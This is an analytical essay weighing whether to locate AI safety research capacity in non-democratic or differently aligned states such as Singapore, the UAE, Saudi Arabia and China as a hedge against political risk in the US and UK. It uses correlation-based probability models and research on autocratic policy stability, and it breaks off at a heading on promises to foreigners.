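# Placing AI safety capacity in non-democratic or differently aligned states as a hedge against political risk

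## What is being hedged, and the states proposed as hosts

AI safety capacity is the people, institutions, money, computing power, model access, legal authority and convening power used to study and reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence. Most of it is in a few Western democracies, chiefly the United States and the United Kingdom. After an election, or just a change of minister, a government there can close an institute, shrink it or assign it other work, and people who build such institutes worry about losing several at once. One proposed answer is placement, which means putting part of the capacity in a state subject to different political changes, in any form from a shared testing method to a full research institute. The main candidates are Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and China.

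Placing AI safety capacity in other states is usually called a hedge, but "diversification" is more exact, because it means spreading capacity across places whose losses do not fully coincide. In finance, a hedge is a holding that gains when the main one loses. A laboratory in Singapore would gain from a closure in Washington only if it hired the people who had lost their jobs. The looser sense of "hedge" does no harm as long as nobody expects the second site to replace what the first one lost.

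### The changes of 2025 and American politics since

In 2025 the British and American governments renamed and refocused their AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced AI for serious risks. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a remit covering weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"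 of American technology by foreign governments.

The two bodies have fared differently since. Kyle insisted that the British institute's work "won't change" and gave it an extra team on criminal misuse. The American centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will soften the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more standing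 and money.

American policy may now swing back. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a strong bill in early 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any such bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought at most 56 and 261 were possible. Hashim thinks President Trump might sign the bill anyway.

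The winners may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because many different kinds of Democrat won. But Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails. Some changes, such as more congressional oversight, need no presidential signature, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more oversight in the coming year. The House science committee had already approved a bill in June to write the American centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), and a statute would make another renaming, or a closure, harder.

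So the danger at home looks more like volatility than steady decline, and a second site has to sustain work through a downturn of perhaps two or four years. An institute that takes three years to build would do little in the current downturn and would mainly be useful in the next one.

### Which parts of capacity can move

Researchers are, in theory, the easiest part of safety capacity to move. The essay *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* places most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with Singapore among the honourable mentions. It says mid-career people often cannot move, however much they believe in the work, and recommends shared offices in the cities where they already live. The essay is concerned with places like Seattle and Montreal, and its argument does not involve political risk. But its reasoning also applies to a host state, meaning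 the state that would take the second share of capacity. Such a state will probably get further by training and hiring its own people than by bringing in researchers from California.

Evaluation teams, which test models for dangerous abilities, are harder to move than their individual members. A team can easily take its software and unclassified tests abroad, but its knowledge of real threats often comes from security agencies at home. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's laboratory, and the American centre is mandated to coordinate with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence community. Such agencies will not extend that relationship to an office in Riyadh just because they have worked with its staff before.

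Access to computing power depends on permission as much as on money. The US Department of Commerce has authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy advanced American semiconductors, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is a lot of hardware by the standards of safety research, but the US government can refuse the next request. A resource like this, which both the home site and the host site rely on, is a common dependency.

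Access to frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability, would also be difficult to secure. The American centre tests unreleased commercial models through voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. A body in Singapore or Abu Dhabi would need the consent of many of the same companies, without a large government to encourage them to give it. Models with published weights are the exception, since anyone with enough hardware can download and test them.

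Money is the easiest resource to move abroad, but it could also be used to hedge at home. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls American AI policy "erratic" and expects employees of AI companies to bring large new fortunes into safety work as their firms go public. Leicht advises them to build "a roster of uncorrelated bets" inside American politics, with separate organisations that can talk to the populist right, the pro-technology centre and the left, so that no one party's defeat sinks them all. This would also diversify against political risk, without a foreign host. The same donors might pay for a site abroad, but a fall in AI share prices would then hurt the foreign and domestic sites together.

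Legal authority cannot move to another country. If Congress repealed an American power to demand tests or block a release, no foreign statute would replace it, because a host's law binds only the companies that operate or sell there. The American centre has little such power now, since its agreements with developers are voluntary. Convening power, the ability to get governments and companies into one room, belongs to whoever sends the invitation. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament, Kyle tied Britain's effort to "the democratic world rallying together". A host outside that circle would have to bring together its own participants, and might do so more successfully for talks that include China but less successfully for talks among allies.

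Placement can therefore preserve knowledge and testing skill. It can do very little for a government's hold over the developers.

### Two different ways of being different

A non-democratic state is one where voters cannot in practice remove the government through free and fair elections. A differently aligned state is one whose foreign policy or political values do not follow those of the Western democracies, whatever its form of government. Türkiye is an autocracy on most measures but a member of NATO, while South Africa is a democracy but belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia.

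The lack of competitive elections might shield a safety body from swings in the host's own politics, and political distance from Washington might shield it from swings in American politics. A host that lacks competitive elections but is close to Washington could keep the same government for decades and still drop a project if the White House asked.

For the democratic axis the most detailed data come from V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg that pools the judgements of more than 4,200 experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines two components. The electoral one covers the quality of elections and the freedoms around them; the liberal one covers courts, legislatures and the rule of law as checks on the executive. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these figures for 2025:

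| State | V-Dem regime type | Liberal Democracy Index | Electoral component | Liberal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| UAE | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
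| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough for it to count as a democracy. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and China are at the bottom of every index in common use. Singapore is not, and its classification varies by index. Freedom House, which scores political rights and civil liberties, has for years rated Singapore "partly free", its middle category. The Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a "flawed democracy" for most of the past decade, using a scale that also measures how well a government functions, the area where Singapore scores best.

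V-Dem's scores show the same split. Singapore ranks 167th of 179 countries for political participation, yet it scores slightly higher than the United States for checks on the executive, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Malaysia has the same overall score as Singapore, 0.36, but V-Dem classifies it as an electoral democracy. In a commentary printed with the report, four of the project's principal investigators call the breakpoints between its categories arbitrary. For a hedge, Singapore's label matters less than its continuous rule by one party, which is little disputed. The People's Action Party has governed the country since 1959.

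The home states, where the capacity is now, are themselves becoming less democratic. The American score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, and Nord and colleagues no longer classify the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. They also list the United Kingdom among the countries becoming less democratic. They found American elections largely unaffected so far, and the opposition's winning Congress in the midterms is consistent with that.

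Alignment has no equally settled scale. For AI, a good rough test is whose permission a state needs. China is the United States' main rival and develops its own models. The two Gulf monarchies' political values are far from those of Western democracies, but their largest AI projects run on chips that the United States licenses, so in AI they are closer to the United States than their regime scores suggest. Singapore is between the United States and China. It works closely with the American military without being a treaty ally, and China is its largest trading partner.

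### The argument in five premises

Put as a chain, the case for placement needs five things to be true.

1. Shocks to safety capacity in Western democracies tend to coincide. The events of 2025 give this some support. Fortune (2025) remarked that Kyle "struck a very similar note" to an earlier warning against risk aversion, apparently the one that JD Vance, the US vice president, had given in Paris that week. But the British institute came through with a new team and about eight times the American budget, which looks more like one bad shock and one mild one. If allied democracies swing at different times, the premise fails and they can cover for each other. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, written from the National University of Singapore, hands the job to just such a group: Britain, Germany, France, Canada, Australia, Japan and others. None of the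 four candidate hosts is on the list.

2. Shocks in the candidate states coincide less with those in the West. Common dependencies are the main threat to this premise. Multiplying the two sites' chances of closure gives the risk of losing both only if the closures are independent, and a single American decision on chips or model access could cripple a home institute and its Gulf partner in the same week. The premise also fails if a host government simply takes its cue from Washington.

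3. Capacity placed there would last. A government that need not fear elections can keep a policy for 20 years. It can also cancel one overnight, with no court or legislature to slow it down, and the low liberal scores of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and China measure exactly that absence. The premise is false if such governments drop programmes about as often as elected ones do. The comparison has to be a fair one, though, and a home institute that loses two directors in a year sets a low bar.

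4. The capacity would stay usable, which means that it could still do its job and that others would believe its results. An institute can survive with its staff and budget intact and fail this test. It fails if officials choose which findings appear, if developers refuse to share their models, or if the governments that most need the results dismiss them because of where they came from. The American centre's silence since the summer is a reminder that democracies can lose usability too.

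5. The placement would not cause harm that outweighs the gain. Tests for dangerous abilities can teach a host's military or police what those abilities are. A respected institute can lend its good name to a government that jails its critics. There is a duller cost as well, which *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* raises against its own proposal: the few people able to set up a new centre are needed elsewhere, and drawing talent away from places where it is already dense may lose more than it gains.

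The five premises are not independent, but if they were, and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would hold about a third of the time. They also matter in different ways. If the first fails, diversification is still sensible, but the host would be in Ottawa or Tokyo instead. The second and fourth are in tension, most of all for China. The more politically distant a host is from Washington, the less likely one decision is to close both sites, but the harder it is to get access to American models there or to have the results believed in the West.

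## When a second location lowers the risk of losing capacity

A second site can protect AI safety work through diversification or a strict hedge. Diversification means running two teams at the same time in normal years, so that a single political shock is less likely to stop all the work. For example, a government could pay for one group of model testers in London and another in Singapore. A strict hedge gains when the home site loses. It could be a fund in the host state that stays unspent until an institute at home closes, and is then used to hire the institute's staff.

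Finance writers often use "hedge" more loosely. In *Is Gold a Hedge or a Safe Haven?*, Baur and Lucey (2006) define a hedge as an asset that is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with another on average, and a safe haven as one for which this is true in times of stress. They found that gold was a safe haven for shares only after extreme falls, and then for about 15 trading days. Behavior in a crisis also matters most for safety capacity, because a host state that acts independently in ordinary years is little use if it follows Washington when Washington shuts down safety work.

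A university in the host state could keep a backup copy of the home institute's test software, unclassified results and manuals, updated every month and used only when needed. This costs little, but a backup has no staff. An option to expand later is a small presence that can grow quickly, such as a registered body with two employees, a bank account and permission to hire foreigners. *Have your views on moving abroad changed in the last 12–24 months?* (Benevolent_Rain, 2025) suggests something similar for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work and has much of its money, talent and organisation in the United States. Under that proposal, groups in stable democracies could host legal entities. Backups and options both take time to start up, so they may help little if the downturn at home is short.

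### The chance that both sites close

Diversification is the easiest of the four to quantify. Let p₁ be the chance that the home site closes over some period, and p₂ the chance that the second site does. A site also counts as closed if a political shock ends its safety work but the building stays open. If the closures are independent, the chance of both is p₁ × p₂. If they tend to happen together, the chance is higher.

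The correlation, ρ, measures that tendency. For two yes-or-no events, it is the chance of both minus p₁ × p₂, divided by the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the chance of losing both sites:

P(both close) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) use this formula in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* and note that the probability of each event and the correlation between the two completely describe such a pair.

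As an illustration, two democracies might each have a 0.3 chance of closing their site over a four-year term, with a correlation of 0.5 between the closures. The formula then gives a 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195 chance that both close. Replacing one democracy with a host that has a 0.4 chance of closing its site, independent of closures at home, lowers the chance of losing both to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The pair is safer even though the new host is more likely to close its site than the democracy it replaced.

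| Outcome (illustrative) | Two democracies | Home democracy and uncorrelated host |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites survive | 0.595 | 0.42 |
| Exactly one survives | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Both close | 0.195 | 0.12 |

Correlation has an even larger relative effect when closures are rare. *Monte-Carlo Simulations of the First Passage Time for Multivariate Jump-Diffusion Processes* gives an example from credit risk in which the chance that two firms both default is 0.25 per cent if they are independent and 2.15 per cent, almost nine times as much, if they have a correlation of 0.4. So someone who thinks closures are unlikely has more reason to ask whether they would happen together.

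If the chance of closure is 0.3 for the home site and 0.4 for the host, the bounds that Miralles-Dolz and colleagues give limit the correlation to between about −0.53 and 0.80. At the upper limit, the home site never closes without the host closing too, so the second site gives no protection. *Correlation breakdown, copula credit default models and arbitrage* (2009) describes the same pattern among borrowers, who at maximum correlation default in a fixed order, the riskiest first. At the lower limit, the host always survives a closure at home. This is the closest a yes-or-no model gets to a strict hedge, though the host still does not grow.

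### Where the advantage disappears

The host in the example can get somewhat worse before the second democracy becomes the better choice. If only one number changes at a time, the gain vanishes when:

- the host's own chance of closing exceeds 0.65, because 0.3 × 0.65 is 0.195 again;
- the correlation between home and host exceeds about 0.33; or
- the chance that the host's surviving capacity stays usable falls below about 0.58.

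The third figure comes from counting a surviving but unusable host as a loss. The chance of having no usable site is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.6u), where u is the host's usability, which equals 0.195 when u is 0.58. This generously assumes that the second democracy is fully usable. If it is not, the host needs to be only 0.58 times as usable as the democracy.

A correlation of 0.33 can be illustrated with a case in which a single decision, such as an American cut-off of chips or model access, would close both sites, and all other threats to the sites are independent. If the total chance of closing is still 0.3 for the home site and 0.4 for the host site, the gain disappears once the chance of that decision reaches about 0.15. For a second site to help, at least half of the home site's risk of closing must therefore come from threats that don't affect the host site. That is a demanding condition for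 the Gulf states, which rely on American chips.

A host can be well inside each of the three limits and still fail to lower the risk. For example, if the host has a 0.5 chance of closing, a correlation of 0.1 with home and a usability of 0.8, the chance of having no usable site is 0.198, slightly higher than with two democracies.

The choice of democracy matters just as much. If the second democracy's correlation with home were below about 0.14 instead of 0.5, it would lower the risk of losing capacity more than the uncorrelated host would. A supporter of placement therefore has to show that political risk in the available democracies is correlated with risk at home, as well as that risk in the host state is less so.

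### What the lower risk costs

In *Portfolio Selection*, the paper behind modern portfolio theory, Markowitz (1952) asked investors to consider both the expected return and its variance, which measures how widely the results spread. An investor can usually reduce the variance by giving up some expected return. In the example, if half of the capacity is at each site, two democracies give an expected surviving share of 0.70 and a variance of 0.1575. Using the riskier host lowers the expected share to 0.65 and the variance to 0.1125. These figures leave out the cost of a second director and a second set of computers.

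Markowitz also explained why adding more sites is a poor substitute for adding different ones. Sixty railway shares are less diversified than a portfolio of the same size that includes utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. He later called the resulting limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance" (*Markowitz Revisited*, 1976). The limit is severe here. If every pair of democracies had a correlation of 0.5, it would take an even split over 14 of them to bring the variance down to 0.1125, the figure for home and one uncorrelated host, and nobody is going to build 14 institutes.

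Whether the trade is worth making depends on what half of the capacity can do by itself. One surviving team may be enough if its main job is to preserve methods, train newcomers and help rebuild the other site when politics changes. The chance of losing both sites then matters most, and the host lowers it from 0.195 to 0.12. But if testing a new model before release takes 40 specialists and a large computing cluster, 20 specialists with half a cluster may miss every deadline. Both sites must then survive, and the host lowers the chance of that from 0.595 to 0.42. An undivided team in one democracy, with a 0.70 chance of surviving, would do better than either pair.

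Between these extremes, the host is the better choice if half the capacity delivers more than about 70 per cent of the value of the whole. If the host's usability is only 0.8, this threshold rises to about 87 per cent. Shared methods and basic research may well meet it, but work that needs a minimum scale or constant contact with developers probably does not.

### Estimating a correlation from very few events

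The example assumes a known correlation, but in practice the correlation is the hardest number to estimate. The first government-backed AI safety institutes date from late 2023, so most have seen one change of government at home or none. Even forty years of data could easily give the wrong impression of the correlation. Suppose two institutes are observed over ten four-year terms. Each has a 0.3 chance of closing in any term, and reopens for the next term if it closes. If the closures were independent, there would still be a 23 per cent chance of two or more joint closures. If the correlation were 0.5, there would be a 39 per cent chance of one or none.

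Credit analysts have far more data, yet Gordy and Heitfield (2010), in *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, found that the usual estimators, if unrestricted, have large biases in samples of realistic size. Correlation also depends on the length of the period. *Correlated Random Walks and the Joint Survival Probability* (2008) cites estimates by Lucas in which the default correlation between Ba-rated firms is 2 per cent over one year, 6 per cent over two and 15 per cent over five. Two institutes' fortunes could likewise look unrelated from one budget to the next but move in the same direction over a decade.

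The best substitute for a measured correlation is evidence about causes, beginning with the economy. Kayser (2009), in *Partisan Waves*, found that voting intentions in eight European countries moved with the international business cycle, and that support for parties associated with higher taxes and spending rose and fell across borders. Fortunato, Williams and Juhl (2024), in *The Economic Roots of Cross-National Similarity in Voter Preferences*, compared how voters in 30 European democracies placed themselves on a left-right scale between 1976 and 2022. The electorates grew more alike on average. Pairs of countries became more similar as their economies did, as they traded more with each other, and when both belonged to the European Union or the eurozone. These findings are a reason to expect correlated politics among close trading partners, and to look for a second site outside the same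 bloc. The evidence is indirect, however, because two electorates can be alike without changing in step, and very few people base their vote on the future of a testing institute.

Voters in different countries can also remove their governments at the same time without agreeing on anything else. *Like Canada, Australia has rejected Trump's disruption*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, describes how voters in 2024 punished ruling parties on both the left and the right in Britain, France, Japan, India, South Africa and elsewhere. The turnover itself may endanger an institute, because new ministers like to reorganise what they inherit. The British and American governments that renamed their institutes in 2025 were on opposite sides of politics, and both were less than a year old.

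In 2025, centre-left incumbents won upset victories in Canada and Australia within days of each other. *Can Donald Trump Shape the Outcome of Elections Abroad?* (2026), based on a survey of 1,008 people after the two votes, found that the salience of Trump as an issue was linked to how people voted in both countries, more strongly in Canada. The Insider's *The Trump effect* adds defeats for pro-Trump candidates in Hungary, Romania and Denmark. If a political shock in Washington pushes voters elsewhere the other way, the correlation between some democracies could be close to zero or even negative. The survey shows only an association, and none of these elections was about AI, but the results make a correlation of 0.5 for every pair of democracies look too high.

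Recent budgets suggest the same. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute (*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Hürriyet Daily News). That is about 16 times the American centre's yearly budget. The two institutes changed course together in 2025 but have since diverged, though this is only one pair of countries over two years.

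Markowitz thought estimates of this sort should combine statistics with "the judgment of practical men", who would adjust the figures for whatever the computation had missed. Estimates for AI institutes have to rely mostly on judgement. The most useful exercise is probably to list the decisions that could close each site and mark those that would close both.

Ranges are also more honest than single numbers. The method of Miralles-Dolz and colleagues allows for them, because the highest and lowest inputs give the highest and lowest chances of joint loss. If the correlation between the two democracies is between 0.2 and 0.7, the chance that both sites close is 0.13 to 0.24. If the host's own chance of closing is between 0.3 and 0.5, and its correlation with home is between 0 and 0.4, the chance is 0.09 to 0.24. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the formula cannot establish which pair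 is safer, though it does show which facts would decide that.

### When surviving capacity serves other ends

A safety institute can become worse than worthless to the people who built it, a risk that ordinary portfolio arithmetic leaves out because a share's value can't fall below zero. If a host government takes over a team that knows how to find dangerous abilities in AI models, the team may use that skill just as effectively for the wrong purpose.

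A harm term brings this into the sum. Let c be the chance that a surviving host site is captured in this way. Let h be the damage that follows, where 1 means as much damage as a working site does good when no other is left. A captured site is also unusable for its original purpose. With the other numbers as before, the net gain from choosing the host over the second democracy is:

0.075 − 0.18c − 0.6ch

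The first figure is the original gain, 0.195 minus 0.12. The second is the protection lost when the home site fails and the captured site can't replace it. The third is the harm term. If capture does no further damage (h = 0), the gain disappears when the capture risk, c, reaches 42 per cent, the same usability limit as before. A capture risk of about 10 per cent cancels the gain if h is 1, and about 5 per cent does so if h is 2.

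These limits are low because the host site can do harm in more situations than it can help. It is needed only if the home site closes and the host survives, a probability of 0.18. A captured site can do damage whenever the host survives, a probability of 0.6, even if the home site stays open. A backup copy or a small option gives a government less to capture, and with a doubtful host that may matter more than the months it would take to expand.

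Democracies can capture their institutes too, so the harm term belongs on both sides of the comparison. When h is 1, each percentage point of capture risk in the second democracy raises the acceptable capture risk in the host by about one point. The comparison depends on the difference between the two risks, and nobody has good data on either.

A similar argument about nuclear security depends heavily on its assumptions. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards on its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One of them might work for the attackers, guards might rely on each other to do the work, and managers might take more risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support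 for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's own hypotheses, it shows that these mechanisms can operate but not how often they do.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on numbers nobody has. In one of Sagan's models, each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and the force becomes useless at six guards. If each new guard instead lowers it by 15 per cent of its current level, the force never collapses. Bunn also noted that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 makes little difference. A larger force also makes it possible to have two people present for every critical task.

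Two institutes are much closer to five guards than to 20, so the capture of one would matter a great deal. They could adopt the two-person rule, for instance by requiring each site to get the other's agreement before publishing or handing over sensitive results. But if the home site closes, the host must either stop work or go on without the check.

Sagan's point about people relaxing also applies to the home site. The formula treats that site's chance of closing as fixed, but a finance minister who knows of a second team abroad may find it easier to cut the one at home. With the uncorrelated host, the home site's chance of closing could rise from 0.3 to about 0.49 before the chance of losing both sites returned to 0.195. At that point, the expected surviving share of capacity would have dropped to 0.56, compared with 0.70 for two democracies.

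## Whether non-democratic governments keep their policies longer

Many supporters of placement would give a non-democratic host state a lower chance than a democracy of closing its safety institute over four years, for example 0.3 rather than 0.4. Singapore has had the same ruling party since 1959 and China since 1949, while the American presidency has changed party at each of the last three elections.

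How long a regime has lasted is weak evidence of how long its programmes will last. The Chinese Communist Party put farmers into communes in the 1950s and broke the communes up around 1980, without leaving office in between. A government can also keep its domestic policies stable and still break agreements with foreign partners. So a foreign-backed institute is at risk if the regime falls, changes its mind, or drops the foreign partner while keeping its other policies.

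### How long regimes last

Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, sort dictatorships by whether a party, the military or a single person controls access to office and policy. Insiders topple far more dictators than popular uprisings do, so a leader's survival depends on how easily insiders can act together. Officers can remove a leader most easily because they have a hierarchy and weapons. Party officials are organised but lack weapons. A personalist ruler's supporters lack both advantages, because the ruler picks them and they compete for favour. Personalist rulers are therefore the hardest to remove and the freest to change course, so a long reign is not a reliable sign of steady policy.

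A ruling party that exists mainly on paper does little to help a regime outlast its leader. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng describes Guinea under Sékou Touré, which had a ruling party, regular elections and an assembly that met twice a year. When Touré died in 1984, the army took power within days.

Hereditary monarchies such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE fit badly into this scheme. In *Time is Power*, Abramson and Velasco used the natural deaths of European monarchs to study the effects of long reigns. Monarchs who had ruled longer were more often succeeded by their sons. Their successors were less likely to be deposed by rebels or rivals, or to face limits from a parliament. If the pattern carries over to the Gulf, a long reign makes the dynasty safer and leaves the next ruler freer to cancel the last one's policies.

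### How often policies change

Leaders often lose power because the economy is failing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a change of leader. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident between 1945 and 2000. It compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. A one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points overall and 2.1 points in autocracies. The study found no detectable effect in democracies.

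Economic growth rose after some autocrats died and fell after others, and these changes roughly cancelled out on average. Inflation also shifted, a sign that monetary policy had changed, but the evidence on taxes, spending and trade was ambiguous. The effect on growth was strong in autocracies without political parties and absent in those with them. Singapore and China have ruling parties, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE allow no parties at all. This evidence therefore suggests that a succession would pose a greater risk to an institute in Saudi Arabia or the UAE than to one in Singapore or China.

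Later work has disputed the contrast with democracies. Only 22 of the deaths were in democracies, so the original study could have missed a real effect there. *Shrinking dictators* estimates that leaders' effects are at least as large in democracies as in autocracies. It also finds that growth in autocracies is so erratic that a leader's record reveals little about the leader. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, then used a new test to compare leaders' records with what chance would produce. They again found significant effects, particularly outside democracies, so the original result has survived, though it is less certain than its fame suggests.

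Studies of economic volatility mostly link democracy to steadier growth. Mobarak (2005), in *Democracy, Volatility, and Economic Development*, found that this link was robust, whereas researchers have long disputed whether democracy makes growth faster. *Political Institutions and Economic Volatility* reports the same link for 95 countries from 1960 to 2005. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, in *Electing for stability*, analysed each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s separately. After adjusting for geography, religion and legal origins, they estimated that democracy lowered volatility by 0.19 to 0.54 of a standard deviation, depending on the decade. The effect was less consistent when they excluded rich countries.

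The study counts a country as democratic only if it was a democracy for the whole decade, and puts every other case in the comparison group. That group therefore includes countries that went through a revolution or a transition as well as countries where the same party ruled throughout. Some of the volatility must come from regimes falling or changing, which is a smaller worry in Singapore than in the average non-democracy.

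Growth is also an indirect measure of policy, since oil prices and harvests affect it too. In *Democracy and policy stability*, Dutt and Mobarak (2016) measured how much fiscal and trade policies varied from year to year and found them significantly more stable in democracies. Dutt's explanation, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Does Democracy Help or Hinder Growth?*, is that a committee voting on uncertain options will pick extreme ones less often than a single ruler will. To test whether democracy was the cause, Dutt and Mobarak used institutions that colonial rule or religion had shaped centuries ago, which today's budgets cannot have influenced.

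Budget data are the closest evidence of how a publicly funded institute would fare. *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) tracked spending categories in four countries that became freer or less free over time. It used a measure called L-kurtosis, which is high when most budget lines barely change and a few rise or fall sharply. A normal distribution scores 0.123.

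| Country | Less free period | Freer period |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 |
| Malta | 0.652 (British rule) | 0.569 (self-rule), 0.499 (2001–11) |

In all four countries, spending was more prone to long stable periods and sudden jumps when the country was less free. Baumgartner and colleagues had considered the opposite possibility, that autocrats adjust smoothly because nobody can block them. They concluded that poor information outweighs this advantage, because a government without a free press or competitive elections can ignore a problem for longer and then has to act drastically. The differences are modest, and Russia's budget still changed more evenly in the country's least free period than Turkey's did in its freest. *Punctuated Equilibrium and Progressive Friction in Socialist Autocracy, Democracy and Hybrid Regimes*,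 which covers 73 years of Hungarian policy agendas, also describes long stability broken by large jumps, and notes that developed democracies show a similar pattern.

Ten stable years in a host state are therefore less reassuring for an institute than they look, because its budget may stay steady until the year it is eliminated.

### Who has to agree to a closure

The standard explanation for stable policy in democracies is the number of veto players, which *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines as the individuals or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Policy becomes more stable as their number rises and as their preferences move further apart. A veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no stability, because any change that suits the others will suit this one too. A single disciplined party that holds every post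 is in effect one veto player, however many chambers and offices the constitution lists.

In *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000), Henisz turned this idea into a measure of political constraints that combines the number of independent branches holding a veto with the spread of preferences across and within them. Henisz later found, in *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility* (2004), that such checks reduce swings in government revenue and spending. Singapore has courts, a parliament and an elected president, but the ruling party controls parliament, so by Tsebelis's count the country has few veto players over ordinary legislation. China and the Gulf monarchies have even fewer.

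Most AI safety institutes, however, get little benefit from the veto players in their own countries. Ministers renamed the British and American bodies in 2025 without needing a vote in the legislature. An institute that exists by executive decision has only one veto player, the executive, whether it is in London or Riyadh. Budgets and tariffs usually pass through a legislature, so national averages for them will overstate how much better a democracy protects such an institute. An American statute would change this, since repealing it would normally take the House, the Senate and the president.

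The research supports the example's ranking of a typical non-democracy as somewhat more likely to close its institute than a typical democracy, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.4 over 0.35 or 0.5. These findings are also averages, and a party state with secure finances may well be steadier than a polarised democracy that runs its institute by ministerial order. Project Syndicate's *The Governance Threat to Prosperity* links growing polarisation to a higher risk of abrupt policy reversals, and most of the data on democratic stability come from calmer decades.

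### The case for governments that need not face voters

Research on AI risk can take many years to pay off, and an elected minister may get no credit for it before the next vote. A ruler who expects to be in office in 20 years has more reason to wait. Amartya Sen called the general form of this argument the "Lee thesis", after Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. Mancur Olson grounded it in self-interest, arguing that a ruler with a secure hold on power will invest in the country's future income because the ruler gains from it. Christopher Clague and colleagues found that property and contract rights tend to be better protected the longer an autocrat has held power.

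In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) answered "probably not". They reasoned that far-sighted government should show in health, education, other public goods and the quality of government decisions, so they combined indicators of these into one score for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Democracies scored at least 0.85 of a standard deviation higher than autocracies in every decade. Growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, with both miracles and disasters. If benevolent planners had produced the miracles, some autocracies should also stand out on the wider score, but the whole distribution for autocracies lay below the one for democracies.

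Singapore was one of the highest scorers outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so the thesis may hold for Singapore but fail as a general rule. Millemaci and colleagues attribute fast growth under autocracy mainly to the regime's self-interest. So a government may fund an unglamorous institute for decades if the institute brings it prestige, investment or security, but it has little reason to continue once those benefits fade. A regime's patience can also run out as its ruler ages. Millemaci and colleagues cite research showing that growth deteriorates as autocrats grow old.

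### Promises to foreigners

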